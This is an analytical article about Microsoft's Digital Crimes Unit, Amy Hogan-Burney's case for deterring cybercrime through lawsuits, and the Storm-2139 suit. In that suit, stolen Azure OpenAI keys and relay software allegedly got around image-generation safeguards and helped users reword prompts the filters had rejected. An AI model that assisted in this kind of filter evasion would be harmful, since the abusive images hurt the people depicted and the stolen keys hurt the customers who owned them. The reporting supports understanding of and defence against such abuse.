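# Amy Hogan-Burney on deterring the misuse of generative AI through legal action

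## Hogan-Burney's role and the case for legal action

Amy Hogan-Burney is a lawyer and Microsoft executive who was running the company's Digital Crimes Unit by 2021 and later oversaw it from a more senior post. The unit is a team of lawyers, investigators and analysts that brings civil lawsuits against cybercriminals, takes over their websites under court orders and refers cases to the police. In December 2024 it used the same methods against people it accused of abusing generative AI, software that writes text or makes pictures on request. Microsoft hopes such lawsuits will shut down the operations they target and discourage other people from trying the same thing.

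Hogan-Burney says she came to cyber work by accident. In a podcast interview, The CyberWire's *How Microsoft Is Redefining Global Cyber Defense* (2025), she told her Microsoft colleague Ann Johnson that she studied engineering and became a patent attorney, but was bored and left to clerk for judges. Some of her cases concerned spent nuclear fuel, which led to an FBI job on weapons of mass destruction. That job no longer existed when she arrived, so she rotated through others, including one on cyber matters at the Justice Department. In an earlier interview with Johnson, The CyberWire's *The Rising Risks of Cybercrime* (2021), she said she had worked on terrorist financing and online undercover operations at the FBI, and that her last job there was in cyber.

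She decided to move to Microsoft in 2013, at first to handle governments' legal demands for customer data. By 2021 she was general manager of the Digital Crimes Unit. The Warsaw Security Forum's *Amy Hogan-Burney*, a 2023 conference profile, describes her as having a broader role in cybersecurity policy and protection, overseeing several teams, including the unit. By November 2025 she was corporate vice president for Customer Security and Trust, the organisation that now includes the unit.

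It is unclear whether she still holds that position. Her newest signed article in Microsoft's index of her posts, dated 1 May 2026, lists her under that title. But Terrell Cox, a deputy chief information security officer, and Mike Yeh, a vice president and deputy general counsel in Customer Security and Trust, signed the opening statement of the company's 2026 Digital Defense Report, its annual survey of threats (Microsoft, 2026). This could reflect a change in leadership or just a different choice of authors. Microsoft does not appear to have announced that she left.

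Since January 2025, Steven Masada, an assistant general counsel in the unit, has signed its main announcements of legal action on Microsoft's policy blog, while Hogan-Burney has signed articles on subjects such as regulation and water-sector security. Her own argument for suing criminals therefore comes from what she wrote and said about older kinds of cybercrime.

### How a civil case works against unknown offenders

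A company can't arrest anyone, but it can sue, and a civil court has powers that the company lacks. People who run criminal services online seldom use their real names, so American courts let a plaintiff sue "John Does", who stand in for people the plaintiff hopes to identify later. In spring 2023 Microsoft brought such a lawsuit with Fortra and Health-ISAC, through which healthcare organisations share security information. It concerned pirated copies of Fortra's Cobalt Strike, a program that security testers use to simulate attacks and that ransomware gangs had adopted. The complaint listed 16 John Does and, as SecurityWeek reported, tied them to gangs such as Conti and LockBit, though the plaintiffs did not know who they were.

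The plaintiff then asks for a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that a judge can grant before the defendant can respond. Federal rules allow this without notice only if the plaintiff shows, with specific facts, that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before the defendant could be heard. The order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. Richard Boscovich, a former federal prosecutor who leads the unit's litigation strategy, said in an interview for Microsoft that secrecy matters because criminals who get a warning will move everything off the web domain before anyone can seize it. The complaint can also stay secret for a while. In the AI case, Microsoft filed under seal in December 2024 and the court unsealed the complaint in mid-January, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious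 Use* (2025).

Boscovich took the legal basis for seizure from asset forfeiture. Someone who registers a domain is in effect leasing property, and if he uses it to spread malware, a plaintiff can ask a court to take it away. The companies that register domains and host servers carry out the order, so it can work against a criminal who lives abroad and never reads it. It works less well when the servers are also abroad. Axios' *Microsoft and cybersecurity firm Fortra go after top hacking tool* (2023) reported that the order in the Cobalt Strike case covered takedowns of addresses in the United States, while Microsoft planned to notify hosting providers in Latin America and the European Union.

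If the judge agrees, a preliminary injunction replaces the emergency order for the duration of the case. By then the criminals may have registered new domains, and returning to court for each one is slow. The unit therefore asked courts to appoint a monitor, a role Boscovich associates mainly with divorce proceedings. When a new domain meets criteria the court has already set, the monitor can hold a hearing by phone within 24 to 48 hours.

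The unit later found a method that doesn't require a hearing. Malware often contains Microsoft's interface code, and American copyright law lets an owner send a hosting provider a notice to remove infringing material. Boscovich credits the idea to *Google v. Oracle*, a 2021 case in which he says the courts ruled that such interfaces are copyrightable. This slightly overstates the Supreme Court's decision, which only assumed they were copyrightable and rested on fair use, though an appeals court had ruled in 2014 that they were.

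A lawsuit can also help find the people responsible. The plaintiff can use discovery, the process by which a party to a case can compel evidence, to seek information about a customer from a domain registrar or host. Hogan-Burney gave an example in 2021, in which one customer had complained about an imposter domain, a web address that looks almost like a real company's. Investigators found 17 more, and Microsoft went to court in Virginia to have them taken down. The unit then used discovery to get information from the provider about a network that it believed was operating in West Africa, and planned to refer the case to the police.

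Often, however, investigators find the names through ordinary detective work. Microsoft's *Bold action against fraud* describes how investigators studied social media pages and payment identifiers to identify the leaders of Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam that sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts. In it, Microsoft lists three things that help make a case worth bringing: a law that fits, a court with jurisdiction, and the company's willingness to name individuals publicly.

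Once the plaintiff learns the defendants' names, it can amend the complaint to include them. A defendant in another country may well ignore the suit. The court can then enter a default judgment, a ruling for the plaintiff because the defendant never answered. The judge generally treats the factual claims in the complaint as admitted, except for the amount of damages, and can make the injunction permanent. The plaintiff therefore wins without a trial of the evidence, but may still struggle to collect money from a defendant abroad.

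### What the lawsuits are supposed to achieve

In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), which named the main defendants in Microsoft's AI case, Masada said the company was acting to stop the defendants' conduct, continue dismantling their operation, and deter others. These aims can succeed or fail separately.

Disruption makes a criminal operation harder to run, for instance by seizing its websites, whether or not it scares anyone. Specific deterrence means that the people Microsoft acted against stop offending because they fear further consequences. General deterrence means that other people hold back because of the example. Suppose a man loses his website and has a new one running within a week. Microsoft has disrupted his operation but hasn't deterred him. If he gives up because rebuilding costs too much, that is still disruption. If he gives up because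 a court filing names him and he now worries about crossing borders, that is specific deterrence. If a stranger reads the filing and deletes his own tools, that is general deterrence.

Nobody at Microsoft seems to have set out the whole argument in one place, but its parts are easy to find.

Hogan-Burney's case for legal action begins with the costs it imposes on criminals. She signed the announcement of the Cobalt Strike case, Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023), which predicted that the action would make the pirated copies less profitable, slow their use in attacks and force criminals to change tactics. Her clearest statement about deterrence came eight months later, when the unit seized websites belonging to Storm-1152. "Our goal is to deter criminal behavior," she wrote in Microsoft's *Disrupting the gateway services to cybercrime* (2023), adding that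 the unit aimed to raise criminals' "cost of doing business" by slowing their attacks. The reasoning makes sense for a supplier like Storm-1152, which had created about 750 million accounts for sale. Ransomware groups bought from it to avoid creating their own accounts, so shutting it down makes more work for all of its customers.

But that is disruption, even if it is called deterrence. Higher costs may well discourage some people, though through price rather than fear, and the effect probably fades once someone starts a new service.

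In 2021 Hogan-Burney described the unit's strategy as four "pillars": disrupt, deter, strengthen Microsoft's own products, and communicate. Deterrence, she said, meant identifying the criminals and referring them to law enforcement. "We could spend our entire lives just taking down the infrastructure," she told Johnson, and it would not be enough until police around the world acted. On this account, the prospect of arrest is what deters criminals, and the unit contributes by supplying evidence.

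*Notorious cybercrime gang's botnet disrupted* (Hogan-Burney, 2022), published in April 2022, adds public naming to the argument. It announced an action against ZLoader, a network of infected computers whose operators stole banking details and later helped to spread ransomware. A court in Georgia had given Microsoft control of 65 of the gang's domains, plus 319 backup domains generated by the malware. The announcement also named Denis Malikov, who lived in Crimea, as a maker of one component. Hogan-Burney explained that the unit chose to name him to make clear that cybercriminals would not be able to "hide behind the anonymity of the internet". Naming him was plainly meant as general deterrence, since it warned others who depend on anonymity that they could lose theirs too.

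Hogan-Burney's colleague Sean Farrell, the lead lawyer of the unit's cybercrime enforcement team, used the strongest wording about deterrence. He said of the Storm-1152 case that publicly identifying people in American court papers "sends a very strong message", and that the results showed "you can have real deterrence". Hogan-Burney is more guarded about results in her own posts, even where she states deterrence as the goal.

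None of these statements really explains why being named would frighten a criminal. American police had little prospect of reaching a man in Crimea, which Russia had controlled since 2014. Perhaps he could no longer travel safely, or his partners stopped trusting someone whom investigators had found. But a criminal who followed the case could also conclude that nothing much had happened to the man after Microsoft named him. Naming seems likely to frighten people to the extent that they expect further consequences, which brings the argument back to what Hogan-Burney said about the police in 2021.

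In her posts, she also predicted that criminals would persist after legal action, which is hard to reconcile with deterrence. She expected ZLoader's operators to try to revive it and the users of pirated Cobalt Strike to do the same, and she called the action against the Cobalt Strike users "not one and done". In the Storm-1152 post, which set deterrence as the goal, she expected other criminals to adapt their techniques, which would mean they were still committing crimes.

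### Disruption without an end

Hogan-Burney has come to expect less from disruption over the years. In 2021 she said the unit had taken to calling its fight against the Trickbot botnet its "advanced persistent disruption", a joke on "advanced persistent threat", the security term for skilled hackers who stay inside a network for a long time. She still hoped for a full takedown of Trickbot, "fingers crossed". In April 2023 she used the joke again for Cobalt Strike, telling Axios that "it is not going to be done on Thursday", the day of the announcement. By November 2025 she was routinely using the phrase for the unit's operations.

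She explained the change in that last interview. When she started, the criminals' infrastructure was in the United States. The unit would bring one case, seize everything, identify the victims and move on to the next. The networks are now much bigger, and she said, "There's no way that we are disrupting these networks in totality."

This weakens the case for disruption but doesn't defeat it. Criminals still need time and money to recover from a seizure, so disruption can work if Microsoft can repeat the seizure with less time and money than they need to rebuild. The court monitors and copyright notices are meant to make repeated action easier, and the unit's newer practice of suing over several tools at once fits the same approach. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes how, in June 2026, the unit used RICO, a racketeering law, to treat two families of malware with shared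 infrastructure as a single conspiracy. Microsoft said the aim was to slow "the system itself".

The case for specific deterrence is weaker. If a network returns under the same operators, the lawsuit did not scare them enough to stop. General deterrence does not require a complete takedown, just as fear of prison keeps some people from burglary even in a town with many burglars, but it does require a consequence that others can see and would want to avoid. Losing a domain is a weak deterrent if its owner can replace it quickly. Hogan-Burney's admission therefore removes most of the support that seizures could give the deterrence claim, which then rests on identification, naming and arrest. Microsoft can identify and name operators, but Hogan-Burney said of six arrests in a May 2025 case that the unit "can't do" that part on its own.

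In the 2025 interview, Hogan-Burney said that a "permissive environment" leads to bad behaviour. She was talking about diplomacy and the norms that governments should accept for attacks on each other's critical infrastructure, so the remark is not evidence of what she thinks about deterring criminals.

Hogan-Burney also does not appear to have spoken directly in public about deterring people who abuse generative AI. When the technology came up in 2025, she gave the example of an old kind of fraud, in which call centres in India used it to impersonate Microsoft and write pop-up messages aimed at older people in Japan. It was Masada who explicitly extended the argument to AI abuse. In Microsoft's *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, from January 2025, he wrote that the unit had worked for nearly two decades to "disrupt and deter" cybercriminals and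 was now applying what it had learned to generative AI. Microsoft made a more modest claim in its later entry for the case in its list of the unit's actions. It credited the seizure with cutting off the group's revenue and raising costs for others who try to exploit new technology, but did not claim that the seizure made anyone afraid.

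## The lawsuit against the Storm-2139 network

Microsoft describes its lawsuit against Storm-2139 as its first legal case to stop people from creating harmful AI content. Storm-2139 is the company's name for a group that allegedly broke into its AI services with stolen credentials and sold access to others. Microsoft filed the case (1:24-cv-02323) in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia.

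### Stolen keys and a sealed complaint

According to a May 2025 article by Microsoft, the case began on a Friday afternoon in July 2024. Phillip Misner, who heads the company's team for detecting and responding to AI incidents, learned that someone was using a customer's stolen API key to make sexualised pictures of celebrities. An API key is a secret code that gives a customer's software access to an online service. This one gave access to Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells the use of OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL-E. Misner's team revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board, and Microsoft began a company-wide security response.

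Stolen keys cause problems for a provider because its safeguards against harmful use, which include filters, monitoring and access rules, partly depend on knowing who the customer is. In Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company said that it filters both the request and the result, and that when it confirms repeated abuse it emails the customer and may suspend the account. If the abuser is using someone else's key, the victim receives the warning and loses access if the account is suspended.

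Microsoft said it did not know exactly how the defendants had obtained all the keys. Programmers sometimes accidentally leave keys in code they publish, and thieves use software to search for them. The victims included companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

On 19 December 2024 Microsoft filed a sealed complaint against ten John Does. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Sues Group for Creating Tools to Bypass Azure AI Security* (2025) reported that Microsoft accused three of them of building the infrastructure and seven of using it. The court granted a temporary restraining order that let Microsoft seize a website. According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*, a Microsoft spokesperson said the company would redirect the site's traffic to its "sinkhole", a server where investigators could analyse it. Microsoft also obtained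 faster discovery and measures to preserve evidence where the defendants' infrastructure was hosted. The seizure was therefore meant to gather evidence as well as to shut down the site, and Masada wrote at the time that he hoped to learn who was behind the service and how it made money.

The filings became public on 10 January 2025. TechRadar's *Microsoft claims its servers were illegally accessed to make unsafe AI content* reported that a repository on GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, had gone offline along with the website. The court granted a preliminary injunction, and on 27 February Microsoft filed an amended complaint naming four people.

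### The alleged operation and the legal claims

In the February announcement, Masada divided the network into creators, providers and users. Creators allegedly wrote the tools, providers adapted them and supplied them to customers, often at several levels of service and price, and users made the pictures. In the complaint, Microsoft used only two groups, "infrastructure providers" and end users. Microsoft counted seven users in the amended complaint and ten in the May article.

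The service allegedly had two main parts. One was a program with a simple interface that let people who couldn't code request images. The other was a relay server that used stolen credentials to send the requests to Microsoft and saved the images to a rented Amazon computer in Virginia. The software also helped users find out which requests the filters rejected so they could reword them. Microsoft alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images, many of them sexually explicit, misogynistic, violent or hateful. The company kept the images and prompts out of its filings and did not name the celebrities.

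Microsoft made seven claims. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, it alleged that the defendants had entered its computers without permission and caused losses well above the law's $5,000 threshold. Two more claims came under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans getting around the technical locks on copyrighted works. Microsoft treated its system of API keys as a lock on its copyrighted software. It accused most of the defendants of getting around that lock, and the alleged suppliers of trafficking in tools for doing so. For each of these two claims, it could ask for $200 to $2,500 per act for at least 2,500 acts, or between $500,000 and $6.25 million.

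The trademark claim is stranger. It concerns a digital label that Microsoft attaches to pictures from its AI service to show where they came from. Because the label contains Microsoft's trademark, the company argued that anyone who spread the pictures could mislead people into thinking Microsoft had sponsored or approved them. But the label was accurate, since Microsoft's service had made the pictures, and Microsoft also alleged that the defendants' system could remove the label.

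In its racketeering claim, Microsoft described the defendants as a single "Azure Abuse Enterprise" that committed wire fraud and fraud with stolen access codes. If Microsoft wins on this claim, it can recover three times its losses. The last two claims are under Virginia law. One is trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's movable property, in this case Microsoft's computers. The other alleges that the defendants interfered with contracts by using up services that Microsoft's customers had paid for.

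The seven claims concern Microsoft's computers, software, trademark and customers, and none depends on the harm to the women in the pictures. This makes sense because Microsoft has to show its own injury. It also sued three users who did not appear to have made anything that broke its content rules, because they had allegedly gained access without permission. The claims would probably not apply to someone who made the same pictures with a free model on his own computer. Boscovich's warning in the May article, "if anyone abuses our tools, we will go after you," was also limited to the abuse of Microsoft's tools.

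### Suing foreigners in Virginia

A court can normally bind only defendants who have some connection to the place where it sits. None of the people Microsoft named appeared to live in the United States, so Microsoft used their internet infrastructure to show a connection to Virginia. The address of the page that distributed the picture program ended in .org, and the organisation that manages all .org addresses is in Reston, Virginia. The relay network's address ended in .net, and Verisign, which manages .net addresses, is also in Reston. The Amazon computer that stored the pictures was in Virginia as well. Microsoft argued that the defendants, given their technical knowledge, must have understood that they were relying on companies there.

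The argument based on web addresses seems stretched. Millions of websites end in .org or .net, and most of their owners have probably never thought about where the registry is. If choosing such an address were enough, a Virginia court could hear a case against almost any of them. The Amazon computer is a better connection, since the defendants allegedly designed their software to send the pictures to it.

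Microsoft could also fall back on a rule for federal claims, which sometimes lets a court count a foreign defendant's connections with the whole country if no single state has enough of them. The defendants allegedly set up their system to run on services from Microsoft, Amazon and Cloudflare, all American companies, and took keys from American customers. These connections look like a stronger basis for jurisdiction than the location of a registry. Jurisdiction over the defendants also matters less for a seizure than for damages, because the registry, not the defendant, carries out a seizure.

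As Security Boulevard noted, two law professors at Indiana University had already asked in the online journal *Lawfare* in 2021 whether restraining orders from local courts were the right way to fight botnets that operate around the world. Hogan-Burney and George Ramsey, a technology litigator at the law firm Crowell and Moring, replied in *Lawfare* in 2023. They agreed that global institutions could help, but argued that "litigation is an effective tool to disrupt cybercrime that is available now" and that it was unreasonable to wait for a better system.

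They were writing about older kinds of cybercrime, but their reply fits the AI case fairly well. Microsoft could seize a domain within weeks, while police in several countries might have taken years to act, if they acted at all. But the reply is a defence of disruption, and has little bearing on whether anyone would be deterred.

### The people Microsoft named, and the ones it didn't

Microsoft placed the four named defendants in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names Suspects in Lawsuit Against AI Hackers* reported that Microsoft considered the Hong Kong defendant a creator and the other three providers. The complaint includes the Hong Kong defendant in only two of its seven claims, trafficking in tools and racketeering. Microsoft alleged that this person had adapted the relay software to work with Google's cloud, using apparently stolen Google credentials.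 It did not accuse this defendant of breaking into Microsoft's own service.

The list of suspects had changed a good deal since December. Microsoft had first believed that all three alleged infrastructure providers lived outside the United States. By February it had traced one to Iran, one to Illinois and one, still listed under an alias, apparently to Austria. The named defendants in the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam do not match any of those three. How much Microsoft learned in about ten weeks supports its view that a lawsuit is a good way to investigate.

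The public can't easily check the identifications, however. Microsoft attributed them to "investigation and discovery" but did not explain in the complaint how it connected each real name to an alias. That is normal at this stage of a case, but being publicly named affects a person immediately, even though the case may never reach a trial that might clear him.

Microsoft dropped its claims against one of the two American suspects, a person in Illinois whom it did not name, to avoid complications if civil and criminal cases ran at the same time. Someone who faces both may refuse to testify in the civil case or ask the judge to pause it, and its evidence can show them what prosecutors have. Microsoft dropped the claims "without prejudice", so it can bring them again. Masada's announcement mentioned the other suspect, who is in Florida, but the amended complaint does not.

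It is unclear whether American police were investigating either of them. Masada referred to "potential criminal investigations", but The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI tools used in celebrity deepfake scheme* described them as "pending". Microsoft was preparing criminal referrals in February, and by May it said investigators were referring people in the United States and other countries to law enforcement. A referral only asks the police to look at a case, and they may not act on it.

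This was awkward for deterrence, because Microsoft named suspects who mostly live beyond the reach of American police and withheld the names of those the police could most easily arrest. Of the four places where the named defendants appear to live, only the UK has a working extradition arrangement with the United States. Microsoft had a good reason to keep the American names secret, and a conviction would probably frighten more people than a court filing. But until there is a conviction, people thinking of selling stolen access have seen only that Microsoft may publish their names.

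### How the members reacted

By the day after the filings became public, one of Microsoft's lawyers had received an email telling him to look for an alias that the company later connected to the defendant in the UK. CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* described a longer message about a chat server offering Azure access for more than $100. The sender also gave the alias of the defendant in Vietnam, promised more details and insisted that "the old guys" Microsoft was suing did not sell anything.

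On message boards that Microsoft was watching, people speculated about who the John Does were and what might happen to them. Some passed around the real name of the defendant in Iran. Others published the names and personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, sometimes with photographs.

In his February post, Masada wrote that this reaction showed how legal action can disrupt a network and "create a powerful deterrent impact among its members". The evidence for disruption and the evidence for deterrence are not equally good. The reaction best supports a claim he left out of that sentence, that the lawsuit produced information. Microsoft said in May that the anonymous tips had helped investigators name defendants, and that the amended complaint then led to more chatter and more evidence. Maurice Mason, a principal investigator in the unit, said that members had begun to inform on one another as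 the pressure grew. Some tips may have been false or self-serving, but investigators can check them against other records, and even a dishonest tip may contain a useful alias or web address.

The evidence for disruption is decent but harder to interpret. Microsoft took control of a website that it considered essential to the operation, and the members' accusations probably made it harder for them to work together, since people who sell stolen goods need to trust their partners. But Microsoft had also replaced the stolen keys, added safeguards and helped customers improve their security. It said in its complaint that replacing the keys ended their use in September 2024, three months before it sued, so the lawsuit can't have caused that first interruption, though it may have kept the group from starting again.

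The defendants may also have been running separate operations rather than acting as a single group. Several allegedly ran their own versions of the relay software, and Microsoft wrote only that "at least two" of them were known associates of one another. The tipster's remark about the "old guys" suggests this too, although he may have been trying to protect his friends. If many people were using copies of the same code, seizing one website would stop only some of them. The racketeering claim would also be harder to prove, because Microsoft has to show that the defendants worked together for a common purpose.

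The lawsuit achieved specific deterrence only if the network's members stopped. At least some of them seem to have been frightened, since they worried about the consequences and tried to shift the blame. But a member would have had reasons to blame somebody else whether he planned to give up or to carry on under a new alias, and a seller might inform on a rival just to get rid of him. Publishing a lawyer's personal details looks more like retaliation than a sign of giving up.

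Microsoft could make a better case with fairly simple evidence, such as whether the known members stopped using stolen keys, whether their chat servers closed, or whether they moved to another company's AI service. It has published nothing like that, but it did release a few screenshots of its own choosing, most of which seem to date from the first weeks after the unsealing. In the complaint, Microsoft predicted that the defendants would "likely resume their attacks" if they obtained more stolen credentials. A plaintiff seeking an injunction has to argue that the threat continues, which gave Microsoft a reason to make this prediction, but it is still hard to reconcile with the claim of a powerful deterrent in a post from the same day. In May, Boscovich said the unit would keep monitoring the network and add defendants "as needed to stop the abuse".

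The screenshots contain almost no evidence about general deterrence, because they come from people who were in the network or close to it. Masada claimed an effect only "among its members". He and Boscovich said that the case sends "a clear message", and Microsoft described the public naming as a strategy to deter other AI abusers, but they were describing what they hoped would happen. Evidence of success would have to come from outside the network, such as a decline in the wider trade in commercial AI model access that thieves gain with stolen credentials.

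### No known judgment or arrest

Almost two years after Microsoft sued, there is no public sign that the case has ended. Law360, a legal news service, lists no outcome on its page for the case, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Neither Microsoft nor the press appears to have reported a default judgment, a permanent injunction, an arrest or a criminal charge.

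Such a case would usually end in a default judgment, which could easily have escaped notice. Microsoft had already won one in the same court against a North Korean hacking group that it sued in December 2019. About 16 months later, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021), Judge Liam O'Grady granted a default judgment and a permanent injunction against two John Does after nobody objected.

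The lack of any reported arrest is more telling, because Microsoft tends to publicise arrests. Its list of the unit's actions includes arrests in Nigeria in December 2025 connected to RaccoonO365, which sold kits for stealing passwords. In February 2026, according to the list, an Egyptian court sentenced members of another phishing business, Fake ONNX, to two to three years in prison. The entry for Storm-2139, listed as "FizzDogg", mentions the seizure and the group's lost revenue but no arrest. Police may still be working on the referrals, since the Fake ONNX sentences came 15 months after Microsoft's action in that case.

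## Persistent offenders and the need for government help

Alongside its case for suing people who abuse AI, Microsoft claims that offenders will keep looking for ways past AI safeguards and that companies can't stop them without government help.

Masada and Hogan-Burney have both called offenders persistent, but they meant different groups. In Microsoft's January 2025 announcement of the Storm-2139 case, Masada wrote that cybercriminals "remain persistent and relentlessly innovate their tools and techniques" to get past even the strongest security measures, referring to people who break into AI services and get around the safeguards. In October 2025, Hogan-Burney was discussing attackers who use AI to commit older crimes. In Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks*, she described attackers as increasingly "sophisticated, persistent, and opportunistic", and wrote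 that they use AI to automate phishing and find vulnerabilities faster. The same day, in AP's *Microsoft: Russia, China increasingly using AI to escalate cyberattacks on the US*, she said that "innovation is going so fast" that organisations must invest in basic security.

The two groups call for different remedies. A fraudster who wants a polite email about an unpaid invoice may never trigger a safeguard, because the request looks harmless. The provider then has little to detect, and much depends on the victim's own defences, which Hogan-Burney emphasised. The people Masada described have to attack the provider's service, so they leave traces and give the provider grounds to sue. Masada's statement, rather than Hogan-Burney's, therefore supports the claim about safeguards. He made it while announcing a lawsuit, with one case as evidence, but it is plausible, since the Storm-2139 software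 allegedly helped users reword requests that Microsoft's filters had rejected.

### What persistence means for deterrence

One seizure achieves little if offenders come back, which is a reason to keep suing. Masada made this argument in Microsoft's September 2025 announcement about RaccoonO365, a service that sold kits for stealing Microsoft passwords. He called the lawsuit "just the start" and said the unit always expects criminals to try to rebuild. Microsoft claimed in a March 2026 post on Tycoon 2FA, another phishing service, that "sustained pressure reshapes the market". Its reasoning is that criminals buy from several suppliers, so losing one can make the others less useful. For example, Tycoon 2FA captured passwords, while some of its customers ran their campaigns on cheap virtual computers from RedVDS, which Microsoft had disrupted two months earlier.

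Repeated action can reduce offenders' earnings even if it doesn't frighten them. EvilTokens, a phishing service that opened in February 2026, took in about $1.1 million by June, according to payments that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase traced. Microsoft shut it down in September. If the unit could close a successor after two months, the operators would probably earn far less.

But the same persistence is evidence against strong deterrence, as it was with ZLoader and Cobalt Strike. In Microsoft's October 2023 post on raids against Indian call centres, Hogan-Burney warned that criminals "will attempt to rebuild their operations". In May 2025 Indian police were raiding call centres again. This suggests that the earlier raids left plenty of others willing to try, but it doesn't prove that specific deterrence failed, because the operators may have been different people.

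Microsoft's *The Digital Crimes Unit* claims that disrupting infrastructure can deter cybercrime, in addition to the threat of arrest. It seems doubtful that seizing websites alone would do so. Microsoft seized 338 from RaccoonO365, which had received at least $100,000. A new domain often costs around ten dollars a year, so replacing them all would cost a few thousand dollars even if each site needed its own. Losing customers who no longer trust the seller may hurt more, and Masada listed that distrust among the benefits.

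Legal action could still deter in a weaker way. Microsoft can't easily count the people who decided not to attack it. Fear can also change how a criminal works without making him stop. CFOtech reported that the operator of Tycoon 2FA refused to sell to Microsoft's investigators without a trusted intermediary. If he was worried about being caught, he probably lost some customers because of it, but he stayed in business.

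### What the partners added in three operations

The May 2025 raids followed the scam that used fake Microsoft warnings to urge older people in Japan to call a support line. According to Microsoft's *Cross-border collaboration* (2025), the group used generative AI to find likely victims, produce the warnings and translate text into Japanese. The scam affected about 200 people, roughly 90% of them over 50.

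The Japan Cybercrime Control Center, a nonprofit organisation, gave Microsoft details that identified the warnings. Microsoft's analysts combined these details with the company's own data. They had taken down about 66,000 malicious domains and web addresses worldwide since May 2024. The Digital Crimes Unit also used the Japanese information to trace the wider business behind the call centres, including the people who made the warnings and processed the payments. It alerted Japan's National Police Agency and India's federal police, the Central Bureau of Investigation. On 28 May the Indian police raided 19 places, arrested six people and shut down two call centres.

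Microsoft could block web addresses without the police, but neither it nor the Japanese authorities could search a building in India. Hogan-Burney gave the same numbers of arrests and call centres in her interview with The CyberWire. She also said the operation had led to the return of $1.3 million, which could go to victims. That figure isn't in Microsoft's June announcement, perhaps because the money was recovered later.

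In the RaccoonO365 case, the first government help was an order from a federal judge in New York that let Microsoft seize the 338 websites. Since July 2024, criminals had used the kits to steal at least 5,000 sets of Microsoft login details from people in 94 countries. AI was a small part of the business, which had only recently begun to advertise an AI-powered service to improve attacks.

Health-ISAC, the health sector's security group, joined the lawsuit because the kits had been used against at least 20 American healthcare organisations. Its involvement probably helped show the judge that the harm went beyond Microsoft's own business. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was hosting some of the criminals' sites, and Hogan-Burney said it cooperated as soon as it was notified. She also credited Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, with helping to explain how the money moved.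 Masada's announcement describes a smaller role, in which the unit was adding a Chainalysis program to its investigative tools. The investigators were also lucky that the group accidentally revealed a secret cryptocurrency wallet.

Microsoft named a man in Nigeria as the leader and referred him to law enforcement. After the December arrests in Nigeria, Microsoft said the service's developer had been arrested, but it isn't clear whether he was the man it had named.

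EvilTokens relied much more on AI. Its customers used a chatbot to search a victim's stolen inbox for people who approved payments and for relationships they could exploit. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud*, reported that about 1,000 criminals had used EvilTokens and that Microsoft linked it to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes. Access cost $1,500 at first and $500 for each renewal. Microsoft matched the service to 13 complaints to the FBI, with losses of about $1.7 million. Total losses were probably much higher, since customers paid $1.1 million for the service and were unlikely to have paid that much to steal only $1.7 million.

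Microsoft again sued jointly with Health-ISAC. Under a court order of 15 September 2026, Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites and disabled more than 175 supporting domains. Coinbase traced the payments, while the security company SpyCloud found compromised email domains in 79 countries. OpenAI also took part, perhaps because Microsoft had found that the service used several AI models.

In August, Microsoft gave London's Metropolitan Police information about the administrators. On 18 September, officers arrested two men, aged 32 and 38, and seized their devices. *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of 'Eviltokens' AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) reported that a police spokesperson had confirmed the arrests to The Record. Both men were released on bail while the investigation continued, and neither had been found guilty.

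This is a much better result than Microsoft's criminal referrals in the Storm-2139 case have visibly produced. But both alleged operators of EvilTokens lived in the UK, where the police were willing and able to act within weeks. Someone running a similar service from Iran would face less risk of arrest. The customers may not have been very frightened, since police had announced two arrests in a business with about 1,000 users. Microsoft and its partners gave police intelligence about some of those customers, and later arrests among them would make the threat of arrest more credible. Masada warned that the model behind EvilTokens "will not disappear".

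The operations support the claim that companies need governments, and so does a Thai police general quoted in Meta's *Leading Tech Companies and Law Enforcement Join Forces* (2026). He said that no "single agency or country acting alone" can solve online fraud across borders. He was not a neutral observer, since Meta was announcing a joint operation, but his point is difficult to dispute.

There is less evidence about people who break through AI safeguards. All three operations targeted fraud or password theft, and AI mostly helped the criminals do familiar things faster. Fraud victims lose money and complain to the police, which gives investigators measurable losses and a reason to act. A group that uses stolen access to AI to make abusive pictures may get less police attention, even if its victims suffer more.

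### What Microsoft asks governments to do

Microsoft's 2025 Digital Defense Report, which Hogan-Burney introduced with the company's chief information security officer, Igor Tsyganskiy, makes detailed requests about consequences for attackers. Most of them concern hostile governments. The report asks states to say publicly and regularly who carried out an attack, using evidence from companies, and whether it broke international law or norms. It also asks them to make clear which acts will bring increasingly severe responses. Those responses could include sanctions, public shaming or the release of secret intelligence, because different attackers fear different things.

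Microsoft also wants governments to forbid companies from hacking back against state attackers, since a private counterattack could cause harm or escalate a conflict. Companies, including Microsoft, can supply evidence and help with a response, but a government has to lead in punishing another state.

The report proposes that governments designate "state sponsors of ransomware", much as they designate sponsors of terrorism. Countries that shelter gangs would face penalties, and victims might be able to sue them. Hogan-Burney argued similarly in her October 2025 post that defence alone won't deter hostile states and that governments must threaten "credible and proportionate consequences".

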